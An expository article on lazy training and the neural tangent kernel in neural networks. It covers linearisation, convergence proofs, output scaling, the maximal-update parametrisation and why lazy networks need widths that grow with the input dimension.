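# Lazy training, and why neural-tangent-kernel guarantees need networks that widen with the input dimension

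## How a network is replaced by its linearisation

Lazy training is a regime in which gradient descent moves a model's parameters so little that, throughout training, the model behaves like its first-order approximation around the initial parameters. The name comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). Most of the work on it concerns neural networks. A network's training loss can have many local minima, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the lowest point. In the lazy regime, theorists can prove that gradient descent fits the training data and how fast it does so.

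The guarantee requires a wide network, meaning one with many neurons in its hidden layer. A lazily trained network can only reweight a set of functions fixed by its random starting parameters. If no weighting of those functions can express the target, longer training does not help, and the network needs more neurons to supply more functions. For a polynomial target of degree l in d input dimensions, the number of neurons needed grows like d^(l−1), even where a handful of neurons could represent the target. The argument uses a little calculus and some linear algebra, and can be shown with the simplest network that has a hidden layer.

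### A two-layer network and its loss

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a single number:

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Each of the m neurons takes the dot product of the input x with its own weight vector wᵢ, also d numbers long, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation, to the result. A common choice is σ(u) = max(u, 0). The network then adds up the m results, weighted by the output weights aᵢ. θ stands for all p = m(d + 1) parameters, which are the md first-layer weights and the m output weights. Their starting values are usually random, and the factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size as m grows.

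Given n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with desired outputs y₁, …, yₙ, the squared loss adds up the squared errors:

L(θ) = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ; θ) − yⱼ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in θ against the gradient of L. Theorists prefer to study the limit of vanishing step size, called gradient flow, in which θ follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, note that gradient flow often approximates both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent well when the step size is of the order of an inverse polynomial in d.

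Whether gradient flow reaches the lowest point depends on convexity. A function F is convex if, for any two points θ and θ′ and any s between 0 and 1,

F(sθ + (1−s)θ′) ≤ sF(θ) + (1−s)F(θ′).

The straight chord between two points on the graph of a convex function never dips below the graph. It follows that the tangent plane at any point never rises above the graph, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attributes the ease of convex optimisation to this property. Any point with zero gradient is therefore a global minimum, so there are no suboptimal local minima.

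The squared loss is convex in the network's predictions but not in its weights, because the predictions depend on the weights non-linearly. For example, with a single weight w, output (wx)², and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(w² − 1)². This is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 but ½ at the midpoint w = 0, where a convex function could be at most zero. Wider networks have many more such pairs of weight settings, because swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, while averaging the original and swapped weights generally gives a different function. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe loss surfaces full of local minima, saddle points and plateaus on which simple gradient methods still tend to succeed, and they regard the explanation as incomplete.

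### The expansion around the starting weights

Linearisation removes the non-convexity by changing the model. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters and b the displacement from them, so that θ = θ₀ + b. The first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters is

g(x; θ₀ + b) = f(x; θ₀) + Σₖ bₖ φₖ(x), where φₖ(x) = ∂f(x; θ)/∂θₖ at θ = θ₀.

This g is the linearised model. The p functions φₖ are its tangent features, and each one measures how much the output at x responds to a small change in one parameter. The model is affine in the parameters, a constant plus a weighted sum, but it is usually nonlinear in the input x because the activation is nonlinear.

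The linearised model g is affine in the parameters, so its prediction at sθ + (1−s)θ′ is the same mixture of its predictions at θ and θ′. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, the chord inequality above therefore holds for each training example and for their sum, which makes the training loss convex in the parameters. With the squared loss, training is ordinary least-squares regression with the tangent features as regressors.

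Any smooth model and its linearisation g start training along nearly the same path, since they agree to first order at θ₀, but g may become a poor approximation later. Chizat and colleagues reserve the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the two paths stay close until the algorithm stops. Very wide networks with the 1/√m factor can behave this way, as can almost any kind of model whose output is multiplied by a large constant.

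### The residual equation

How fast does the linearised model fit its data? Collect the training errors in a list e(t) of n numbers, the residual, with entries eⱼ(t) = g(xⱼ; θ(t)) − yⱼ. Let Φ be the table with n rows and p columns whose entry in row j and column k is φₖ(xⱼ). By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Φᵀe, so gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate db/dt = −Φᵀe. Moving the parameters at that rate changes the n predictions at the rate Φ(db/dt). Putting the two together gives

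de/dt = −ΦΦᵀe = −Ke.

K is an n × n matrix whose entry for a pair of training inputs is the inner product of their tangent features, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σₖ φₖ(xᵢ)φₖ(xⱼ). The function K(x, x′), defined for any two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and the matrix of its values on the training inputs is the Gram matrix. However many parameters the model has, n linear equations govern its training errors.

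Those equations have an explicit solution. The Gram matrix is symmetric and none of its eigenvalues is negative, and the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). If the smallest eigenvalue λ₁ is positive, the whole residual satisfies

‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λ₁t) ‖e(0)‖,

and the training error goes to zero exponentially fast. With λ₁ = 0.01, even the slowest part of the error halves about every 69 units of time. If λ₁ = 0, some combination of the training errors never changes at all, however long training runs.

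λ₁ can be positive only if p is at least n, because ΦΦᵀ has rank at most p. For the two-layer network, this means roughly n/d neurons or more. But p ≥ n is not sufficient. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the simple counterexample of a model whose output depends on only k of its p parameters, with k below n, which may be unable to satisfy n conditions. Proving that λ₁ is positive for a network of a specific width is the hard part of the convergence theorems for wide networks.

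The equation also determines the predictions on new inputs. When λ₁ is positive, training ends at

g(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢⱼ K(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ; θ₀)).

This is kernel regression, a method much older than the NTK. The architecture and random initialisation determine the kernel, which a statistician would normally choose by hand. The formula uses the initial errors on the training points to correct the predictions at every other point, with the kernel as a fixed measure of similarity. If all parameters share the same step size, the solution is the parameter vector closest to θ₀ that fits the data exactly.

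Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel for real networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The derivation above holds for a real network of any width if the tangent features are taken at the current parameters, but K then changes as the parameters move, so exponential decay no longer follows. Jacot et al. proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training tends to a limit that is the same for every random draw of the starting weights, and that it stays at this limit throughout training. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights.

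Jacot and colleagues also plotted the kernel of finite networks of depth four, with inputs on a circle and the target x₁x₂, before training and after 200 steps of gradient descent. The kernel had visibly inflated at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. They also used the kernel's eigenvalues to motivate early stopping for least squares. The error falls fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so stopping early fits the dominant patterns in the data and skips the directions that tend to hold noise.

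The same work also shows that, on the unit sphere, the limiting kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer is positive definite if the activation is not a polynomial. This result bears on how much a lazy network can express. With the polynomial activation σ(u) = u², a two-layer network can produce only quadratic functions of x, whatever its width, so its Gram matrix must have a zero eigenvalue once there are enough training points.

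In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) argues that the infinite-width picture cannot be the crux of deep learning. With the kernel frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result, so the network learns no features. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much the lack of feature learning hurts performance on a given problem. Measuring that requires a closer look at the tangent features.

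### Two kinds of tangent features

The two-layer network has two sorts of parameter, so differentiating it gives two sorts of tangent feature. The derivative with respect to an output weight aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), up to the constant factor. The derivative with respect to a first-layer vector wᵢ is aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x, which is d features at once, one for each coordinate of the input. Each sort defines a model of its own, with the wᵢ frozen at their random starting values in both:

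- the random-feature model, Σᵢ bᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), has m trainable numbers b₁, …, bₘ;
- the neural-tangent model, Σᵢ (cᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x), has m trainable vectors cᵢ of length d, hence md trainable numbers.

A network is already linear in its output weights, so training those alone is training the random-feature model, with no approximation. The neural-tangent model linearises the network in its first-layer weights. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) note in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that "neural tangent" often covers both parts together. They separate the two because the random-feature part has far fewer dimensions when d is large. With m = 500 and d = 1,000, it has 500 dimensions and the first-layer part has 500,000. Misiakiewicz and Montanari add that fitting both parts gives almost the same result as fitting the first-layer part alone.

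The full kernel is the sum of the two contributions:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² (x·x′) σ′(wᵢ·x)σ′(wᵢ·x′)].

At initialisation, the tangent kernel is an average over m neurons with independent random weights. By the law of large numbers, it converges to its expected value as m grows, so the limiting kernel of Jacot and colleagues does not depend on which weights were drawn.

A two-layer network with 2m neurons can come as close as desired to any function that the neural-tangent model with m neurons produces. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a difference quotient. The difference between the outputs of two neurons with weights w + εc and w, divided by ε, tends to (c·x)σ′(w·x) as ε shrinks. This limit is one term of the neural-tangent model, so two neurons can approximate each term. The neural-tangent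 model cannot approximate every network in the same way, and the gap between the two is large.

### What p parameters can reach

The gap arises because a linear model with p parameters can reach at most a p-dimensional set of functions, and the starting parameters fix that set before training. Every function g can produce is f(x; θ₀) plus a weighted sum of the tangent features φ₁, …, φₚ, which depend only on θ₀. The data determine where in this set training ends up. The dimension is less than p when some tangent features are linear combinations of others, so Chizat and colleagues take the rank of the derivative at θ₀ as the effective number of parameters.

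A polynomial whose terms all have degree l in d variables has about d^l/l! coefficients when d is large. A neural-tangent model with m neurons has md adjustable parameters, so it can contain all such polynomials only if m is at least about d^(l−1)/l!. For d = 100, the exact counts are 171,700 coefficients at degree three, which require at least 1,717 neurons, and 4,421,275 at degree four, which require at least 44,213. In *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) make a similar count for symmetric tensors, the multi-dimensional tables of coefficients that correspond to these polynomials. With m components, lazy training stays inside a subspace of dimension at most md, while the space of tensors of order l has dimension of order d^l.

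A count like this shows that a model with too few parameters cannot fit every target, but it doesn't rule out a good fit to a particular one. If the target points in a uniformly random direction of a D-dimensional space, a fixed p-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction p/D of its squared length, so a model with half the required parameters misses half of the squared length on average. Interesting targets are not random in this way and are often very simple, such as a single neuron. Ruling out a good fit for these takes a separate argument each time.

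### One neuron in three dimensions

The smallest useful case has a single neuron with output (w·x)² and three inputs. A quadratic form in three variables has six coefficients, for x₁², x₂², x₃², x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. Start at w₀ = (1, 0, 0) and move by b. The linearised model is

g(x; w₀ + b) = x₁² + 2x₁(b·x) = (1 + 2b₁)x₁² + 2b₂x₁x₂ + 2b₃x₁x₃.

Changing b adjusts three of the six coefficients, but those of x₂², x₃² and x₂x₃ stay zero. A different initial w₀ gives a different set of functions of the same size, because g is always the product of w₀·x and an arbitrary linear function of x. Every such product is zero on the plane where w₀·x = 0.

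Suppose the target is x₂². The linearised model cannot equal it, because the model is zero everywhere on the plane x₁ = 0 and the target is not. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the model's best approximation is x₁²/3, which leaves 8/9 of the target's mean square unexplained. More data would not reduce this error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

The neuron itself also has three parameters, and w = (0, 1, 0) gives the target exactly. Gradient flow started at exactly (1, 0, 0) never gets there, because by symmetry the weight vector never acquires a second coordinate. It does reach (0, 1, 0) or its mirror image from any start with a non-zero second coordinate, which a random start has with probability one. For Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the ratio of the weight vector's component along the target direction to its component perpendicular to it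 grows as exp(4t).

The two models have the same number of parameters but can represent different sets of functions. The linearised model's set is flat and fixed by w₀. The neuron's set is curved and contains the square of every linear function, but not x₁x₂, which the linearised model can represent.

Adding neurons enlarges the flat set. With three-dimensional inputs, a quadratic target has six coefficients. Two neurons have six trainable weights but reach only five dimensions, because both can produce the product (w₁·x)(w₂·x). Three neurons with linearly independent weights reach all six, so lazy training needs three neurons to be sure of fitting a target that one neuron can represent. Three is a small number, but real inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and real targets are seldom quadratic, so we still need to know how many neurons the flat set requires before it contains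 such a target.

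## One model trained at different output scales

A network inherits the limits of its linearisation only if the two stay close during training. Chizat and colleagues attribute this closeness to the scale of the model's output. Width matters because the usual normalisation of a wide network has the same effect as multiplying its output by a large constant. A different normalisation removes this effect.

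### A criterion from one gradient step

Let h(θ) be the list of the model's predictions on the n training inputs and y the list of targets, so the squared loss is L(θ) = ½‖h(θ) − y‖². At the start of training, the first derivative Dh(θ) is the table Φ of tangent features. The second derivative D²h measures how fast Dh changes as the parameters move.

Take one gradient step of size η from θ₀. The loss falls by a relative amount of about η‖∇L‖²/L. The parameters move a distance η‖∇L‖, so the derivative changes by a relative amount of at most η‖∇L‖·‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. Training is lazy if the loss drops a long way before the derivative changes noticeably, which means that the first quantity is much larger than the second:

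‖∇L‖/L ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖.

For the squared loss, the gradient is Dhᵀ(h − y), whose size is roughly ‖Dh‖·‖h − y‖. Substituting this and dropping a factor of two gives the criterion

κ = ‖h(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1.

More directly, κ is roughly the fractional change in the derivative as the parameters travel far enough to remove the error, a distance of about ‖h − y‖/‖Dh‖.

The criterion is rough. Training can be lazy even when κ is large, as Chizat and colleagues note. The estimate of the gradient is also too large when the error lies in a direction that the parameters barely influence, and the parameters then have to move further than κ implies.

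Now multiply the output by a constant α. Both derivatives grow by a factor α, so

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖².

If the starting output h(θ₀) is zero, the starting error is ‖y‖ and κ falls as 1/α. Otherwise, the starting error grows with α and κ levels off.

A common way to get a zero starting output is symmetrised initialisation, which draws half of the neurons at random, then copies each one with the sign of its output weight flipped. The two members of a pair cancel on every input, so the network starts as the zero function, but its derivatives with respect to the parameters do not vanish. Both members of a pair supply the same tangent features up to sign, so the linearised model has half as many distinct features. Subtracting the starting output from the model also makes it start at zero, and leaves the derivatives unchanged.

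A large initial variance can also make a network lazy, for the same reason as a large output scale α. In a two-layer network with activation max(u, 0), multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100, so starting from weights ten times larger is equivalent to setting α = 100.

### The product of two numbers

A simple example is the two-parameter model h(a, b) = ab. Training starts at (1, 0), where the output is zero, and fits αab to the target 2. At the start, the first derivative of h is (0, 1), with norm 1, and the second derivative also has norm 1, so κ = 2/α.

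Gradient flow changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, with the same factor. The quantity a² − b² therefore stays at its initial value of 1, and training ends where ab = 2/α and a² − b² = 1. The linearised model is αb, because at (1, 0) a small change in a has no effect on the product. Training this model leaves a at 1 and moves b to 2/α.

| α | κ | Full training ends at | Linearised training ends at | Distance between the two |
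|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1.60, 1.25) | (1, 2) | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.2 | (1.019, 0.196) | (1, 0.2) | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.02 | (1.0002, 0.0200) | (1, 0.02) | 0.0002 |

All six runs fit the target exactly. At α = 1 the two models take different paths to the fit, and at α = 100 they are nearly indistinguishable. When α goes from 10 to 100, the distance the parameters move shrinks by a factor of 10, and the gap between the two models' end points shrinks by a factor of about 100.

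The zero starting output is essential. If training starts at (1, 1) instead, with α = 100 and the same target, κ is 0.49, and it approaches ½ as α grows. Full training ends at (0.14, 0.14) and linearised training at (0.51, 0.51), so the model is not lazy despite the large scale.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chizat and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table is general. They study gradient flow on the loss divided by α², a change that only resets the clock, since otherwise a larger α would simply make training faster. If the starting output is zero, then over any fixed stretch of training time

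- the parameters move a distance of order 1/α;
- the path of the parameters differs from the linearised path by order 1/α²;
- the predictions of the two models differ by order 1/α.

Dividing the loss by α² makes its gradient of order 1/α, so the parameters move at a speed of order 1/α. Because the output is multiplied by α, the predictions still change by order 1. The model's derivative with respect to its parameters changes by only order 1/α, so the parameter velocities of the model and its linearization differ by order 1/α².

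This theorem does not require a convex loss, but its constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, a better bound limits the relative gap between the predictions to K² times a version of κ, where K corresponds to the number of gradient steps. With κ = 0.0001, the bound guarantees agreement to within 1% after ten steps but is too loose to be useful after a hundred. It is still somewhat useful for large problems, where people usually stop training long before convergence.

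A second theorem covers training for an unlimited time. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, as the squared loss is, and that Dh(θ₀) is surjective, meaning that any small change in the n predictions can be produced by some small change in the parameters. Surjectivity is equivalent to the smallest eigenvalue λ₁ of the Gram matrix being positive. If α is large enough, gradient flow on the original non-convex model then drives the error to zero exponentially fast, and the bounds above hold for all time, except that the bound on the gap between the paths gains a factor of log α.

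The proof for the squared loss bounds how far the parameters move. The derivative changes at a limited rate, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₁/4 inside some ball around θ₀. While the parameters are inside this ball, the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₁t/4). The parameters move at a speed proportional to the error divided by α, so the total distance they travel is at most a constant divided by α. For large α this distance is less than the radius of the ball, so the parameters never leave it.

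Surjectivity is impossible when a model with finitely many parameters has to fit a target on infinitely many inputs. For that case, Chizat and colleagues prove the weaker result that lazy training converges exponentially fast to a local minimum, which in general is not a global one. A better solution may exist farther away than the parameters can travel. This happened with the single neuron (w·x)² that started at (1, 0, 0) with target x₂².

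### Why the factor 1/√m makes wide networks lazy

A two-layer network with an output factor α(m) adds up m neurons and multiplies the sum by α(m). Its κ is easy to estimate if the starting weights are random and the contribution of each neuron averages to zero:

- The m random contributions mostly cancel, so the starting output has size about √m·α(m).
- The squared norm of the first derivative adds up over the neurons without cancelling and is about m·α(m)².
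- The second derivative involves each neuron separately, so its norm is only about α(m).

Putting these together, κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

The network therefore becomes lazy whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. With α(m) = 1/√m, the product is √m, and κ falls as 1/√m. With α(m) = 1/m, known as mean-field scaling, the product stays at 1 and κ does not have to become small.

The two factors differ in how far each neuron must move to change the output. Suppose the output has to change by 1. Under the 1/√m factor, m neurons can do this if each changes its unscaled output by about 1/√m, because m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1, so each neuron hardly moves when m is large. Under the 1/m factor, every neuron has to change by about 1, however many there are. The gradient on each neuron is also smaller, of order 1/m, so the step size has to grow in proportion to m for training to take a reasonable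 time.

In the mean-field limit, the network is an average over a distribution of neurons, and training changes that distribution according to a partial differential equation. The network is infinitely wide in both limits, but training is lazy only in the one with the factor 1/√m.

### Students with too much scale

Chizat and colleagues ran several experiments with a known answer to test whether laziness harms the result. A teacher network with three neurons and random weights labels random points on the unit sphere. A student network with the same architecture but more neurons learns from these examples. Three well-placed student neurons would be enough for a perfect fit.

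With d = 100, 1,000 training points, a student of 50 neurons and symmetrised initialisation, the test error, averaged over ten runs, rose with the variance of the starting weights until it plateaued at the error of the linearised model. The researchers also plotted the lowest test error reached at any point during training, to check whether a lack of early stopping alone explained the lazy students' higher error. In a two-dimensional version with 15 training points and 20 neurons, students with small and large starting weights both reached nearly zero training error. The neurons turned towards the directions of the teacher's neurons when the starting weights were small, but moved only slightly when they were large.

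A shortage of data does not explain the failure either. In another run with d = 100 and 50 neurons, the students trained on fresh samples at every step, which amounts to unlimited data. Those with small starting weights did well, and those with large ones settled at a poor solution. For a range of starting weights in between, the loss was still falling slowly when the run ended, which is a reason not to read the result as a recommendation to start as small as possible.

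They also varied the width, still at d = 100. At large m, the test error was high with the 1/√m factor but fairly close to zero with the 1/m factor. The teacher and the data were the same kind in both cases, so the scaling caused the difference. Accuracy also fell when they raised the output scale of a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark.

More recent work treats lazy and feature-learning training as two ends of a range. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses a single number to move a wide network smoothly from one to the other. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on output scale in networks of finite width, and adds that very small starting weights often make a network learn the components of a task one after another. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that intermediate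 regimes can generalise best, depending on the task, and stresses that the relative scale of the layers matters as well as the overall scale.

### Deep networks and the maximal-update parametrisation

*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) proves a similar rule for networks with more layers. Gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network is lazy, and reaches zero training loss, if the initial scale of the output grows like any positive power of the width. The usual kernel scaling corresponds to the power ½, and mean-field scaling to the power zero, which is the boundary. This matches the two-layer rule, where m·α(m) is √m for kernel scaling and 1 for mean-field scaling.

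Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, let every layer have its own scaling. The size of the starting weights, a multiplier on the weights and the learning rate each scale as a power of the width m. In the infinite-width limit, some choices make the activations or outputs grow without bound, and others keep training from changing the function. With any other choice, either training changes the last hidden layer's activations by an amount that does not shrink with width, or the function evolves by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed max(u, 0) activation and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows.

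In standard practice, the weights after the first layer start at a size of about 1/√m, and all layers share one learning rate η. Yang and Hu use a network with two hidden layers and no activation function to show why this leads to the kernel class. The network's output is f = V·W·h, where h is the list of m values in the first hidden layer, W is an m × m matrix and V is a row of m output weights. Suppose one gradient step updates only W.

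1. W changes by η times the product of Vᵀ and hᵀ, up to a factor that depends on the loss.
2. The output then changes by η(VVᵀ)(hᵀh). Since VVᵀ is about 1 and hᵀh is about m, the change is about ηm. To keep it from blowing up, η can be at most of order 1/m.
3. The second hidden layer changes by η(hᵀh)Vᵀ, which at η = 1/m is about Vᵀ. Its entries have size 1/√m, so at a width of 10,000 each hidden value moves by about 0.01.

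If V starts at size 1/m instead of 1/√m, VVᵀ drops to about 1/m. The output then changes by about η, so the learning rate η no longer has to shrink as the width grows. With η constant, each hidden value changes by about η·m·(1/m) = η at every width.

The first layer still barely moves under this change, and needs a learning rate that grows with m. Making both changes gives the maximal-update parametrisation, often written μP. Yang and Hu prove that it is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer's updates, and the starting output weights, have an effect on the network that neither vanishes nor explodes with width. For a network with one hidden layer it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. Haas (2025), in the doctoral thesis *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, tabulates the rules for stochastic gradient descent in a form that makes them easy to compare:

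| Scaling | Size of starting weights (input, hidden, output layer) | Learning rate (input, hidden, output layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | the same for all three |
| Neural-tangent | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | 1, 1/m, 1/m |
| Maximal-update | 1, 1/√m, 1/m | m, 1, 1/m |

Yang and Hu tested the infinite-width limits on Word2Vec, a method for learning word representations, and on a few-shot image task. The maximal-update limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. In the kernel limit, the learned representations of US cities and states were essentially random, while the maximal-update limit separated cities from states. They also proved that pretraining in the kernel limit is no better than random initialisation for transfer to a new task, because the pretrained features have the same inner products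 as the initial ones.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that nothing inside a lazy network changes during training. It accepts that individual weights and activations stay at their starting values in the infinite-width limit, but it defines features differently, and features in its sense do change during training even in that limit. The disagreement is partly about what "feature" means. The infinitely wide network still learns the function given by kernel regression.

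### Why ordinary wide networks learn features anyway

Most people train networks with standard scaling, and these networks learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that they do so because they have finite width and are trained with step sizes larger than the infinite-width analysis allows.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, find that finite width is not the whole explanation. In their experiments, the best learning rate commonly fell only about as fast as 1/√m, whereas the theory requires 1/m. One possible explanation was that weight updates and activations become less aligned over a long training run, which would permit larger steps. But when they measured this alignment in a transformer, it hardly depended on width after about 2,000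 batches. Another possible explanation was that an early spike in the loss moves training to a flatter region where large steps are safe. They showed that in a simple two-layer linear network under standard scaling, the learning rate still had to fall as 1/m.

They attribute this to the loss function. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which converts the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is the difference between a probability and its target, so it stays bounded however large the outputs become. With a learning rate of order 1/√m, the outputs grow like √m, but the activations and gradients remain stable. In step 3 above, setting η = 1/√m makes the entries of η(hᵀh)Vᵀ of order 1, so the hidden values move by the same amount at every width. Under the squared loss, the growing outputs feed back into the error signal and training diverges.

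Infinite-width theory therefore correctly predicts lazy training under standard scaling for the squared loss, which most lazy-training theory assumes, but its prediction is wrong for cross-entropy at the learning rates people use. Haas and colleagues confirmed this difference between the two losses on multilayer networks and GPT-style language models, with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

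Other optimisers need different learning-rate rules. For Adam, according to *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a layer's maximal-update learning rate is inversely proportional to its number of inputs. For Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update matrix close to orthogonal, *Extending μP* (2026) derives that the learning rate needs no adjustment for width beyond the factor already built into the update. However, *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) calls the question unsettled and points out that large industrial implementations use a rule that amounts to shrinking the learning rate as 1/√m.

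Depth can make a network lazy too. Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a small correction to its input. Suppose there are D blocks, and each correction is the product of two weight matrices times a factor D^(−s). *MuCon* (2026) explains how the exponent s determines whether the network becomes lazy as D grows. Each weight matrix changes by about D^(s−1) during training. The part of the block's change that is linear in these updates has size 1/D, and the part that multiplies the two updates together has size D^(s−2), so the ratio of the second to the first is D^(s−1). With s = ½ and 100 blocks, the non-linear part is a tenth of the linear part, and this ratio keeps shrinking as the network deepens. With s = 1, the two parts stay comparable. The same comparison underlies κ, with output scale in place of depth. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*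 (2026) reports that a recent analysis by Chizat also finds that, for exponents between ½ and 1, each block becomes linear in its parameters as the depth grows.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested a parametrisation of this type that controls width and depth together. As the models grew, the size of the features stayed stable and the loss was generally lower than under standard scaling. The best learning rate for a small model also worked for larger ones, so a team can tune a small model and train the large one once.

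The lazy convergence proof does not apply outside the lazy regime, but some guarantees remain. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves that infinitely wide networks under the maximal-update parametrisation learn linearly independent features, and that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum. The lazy theorem above establishes that training converges and how fast, whereas this result assumes convergence.

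## Fitting n training points with a very wide network

Chizat and colleagues proved that training reaches zero error once the output scale α is large enough. A network of width m with the usual factor 1/√m has no α to adjust, so it must be wide to stay lazy. Early proofs that gradient descent fits n training points exactly assumed widths of order n⁶ or more. For random inputs, later work reduced this to nearly n/d, which is also the smallest width at which a linearised network can fit every possible set of labels.

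### The network and its smallest eigenvalue

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) gave what became the standard proof. It uses a two-layer network with the ReLU activation, max(u, 0). The first-layer weight vectors are drawn from a standard Gaussian and then trained, while the output weights are set to +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed. The proof assumes that the inputs have unit norm, no two inputs are parallel, and the labels are bounded.

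Call a neuron active on an input x if w·x ≥ 0. The Gram matrix at time t then has a simple form:

K(t)ᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

For two inputs at an angle φ, the expected fraction at the start is (π − φ)/2π. Let K∞ be the matrix of expected values and λ₀ its smallest eigenvalue. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive. The tangent feature of an input, as a function of w, jumps when w crosses the plane perpendicular to that input. Inputs that are not parallel have different planes, so no weighted sum of their features can cancel everywhere.

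λ₀ can still be tiny. With only two inputs, it is 0.5 if they are at right angles, about 0.018 if they are 0.1 radians apart, and about 0.0016 at 0.01 radians. The final width bound contains 1/λ₀⁴, so moving from 0.1 to 0.01 radians multiplies it by about 16,000.

### How the proof closes its circle

The proof starts with K(0), the Gram matrix before training. Each entry is an average over m independent neurons, so it lies within about 1/√m of its expected value. Combining the errors in all n² entries puts K(0) within about n/√m of K∞. Changing a symmetric matrix by some distance lowers its smallest eigenvalue by at most that distance. A width of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithm, therefore keeps the smallest eigenvalue of K(0) above 3λ₀/4.

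Next, Du and colleagues show that K barely changes if the weights barely move. K depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. A neuron that moves by at most R can become active or inactive on an input x only if w·x started within R of zero. Since w·x starts as a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most 0.8R. Each entry of K involves two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average, and the total change over all n² entries is at most 1.6n²R on average. If R is a small enough constant times δλ₀/n², where δ is the failure probability the theorem allows, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

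Conversely, the weights barely move if the matrix is stable. While the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, the residual equation gives ‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−λ₀t/2)‖e(0)‖. Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)·‖e(t)‖. Adding this up over unlimited time bounds the distance that any one weight vector travels:

R′ = 2√n ‖e(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

Each of the last two steps relies on the conclusion of the other, but we can prove both conclusions together when R′ < R. Suppose some weight vector does move a distance R from its start, and let t₀ be the first time this happens. Until t₀, every weight vector is within R of its start, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2. This eigenvalue bound implies that every weight vector is within R′ of its start at t₀, which contradicts the choice of t₀. So no such time exists, and both bounds hold for all time.

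This argument requires the weight vectors to move continuously, so that none can jump past the distance R. For gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/n², Du and colleagues use induction over steps instead, with the same width requirement.

The main width requirement is the inequality R′ < R, which rearranges to m > C n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(δ²λ₀⁴) for some constant C. The squared starting error is of order n/δ, so the proof needs a width of order

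n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³).

Of the six powers of n, four come from adding up n² matrix entries and then squaring to solve for m, one comes from the bound on the speed of the weights, and one comes from the starting error. Of the four powers of λ₀, two come from how long the weights keep moving and two from the limit on how much the matrix may change.

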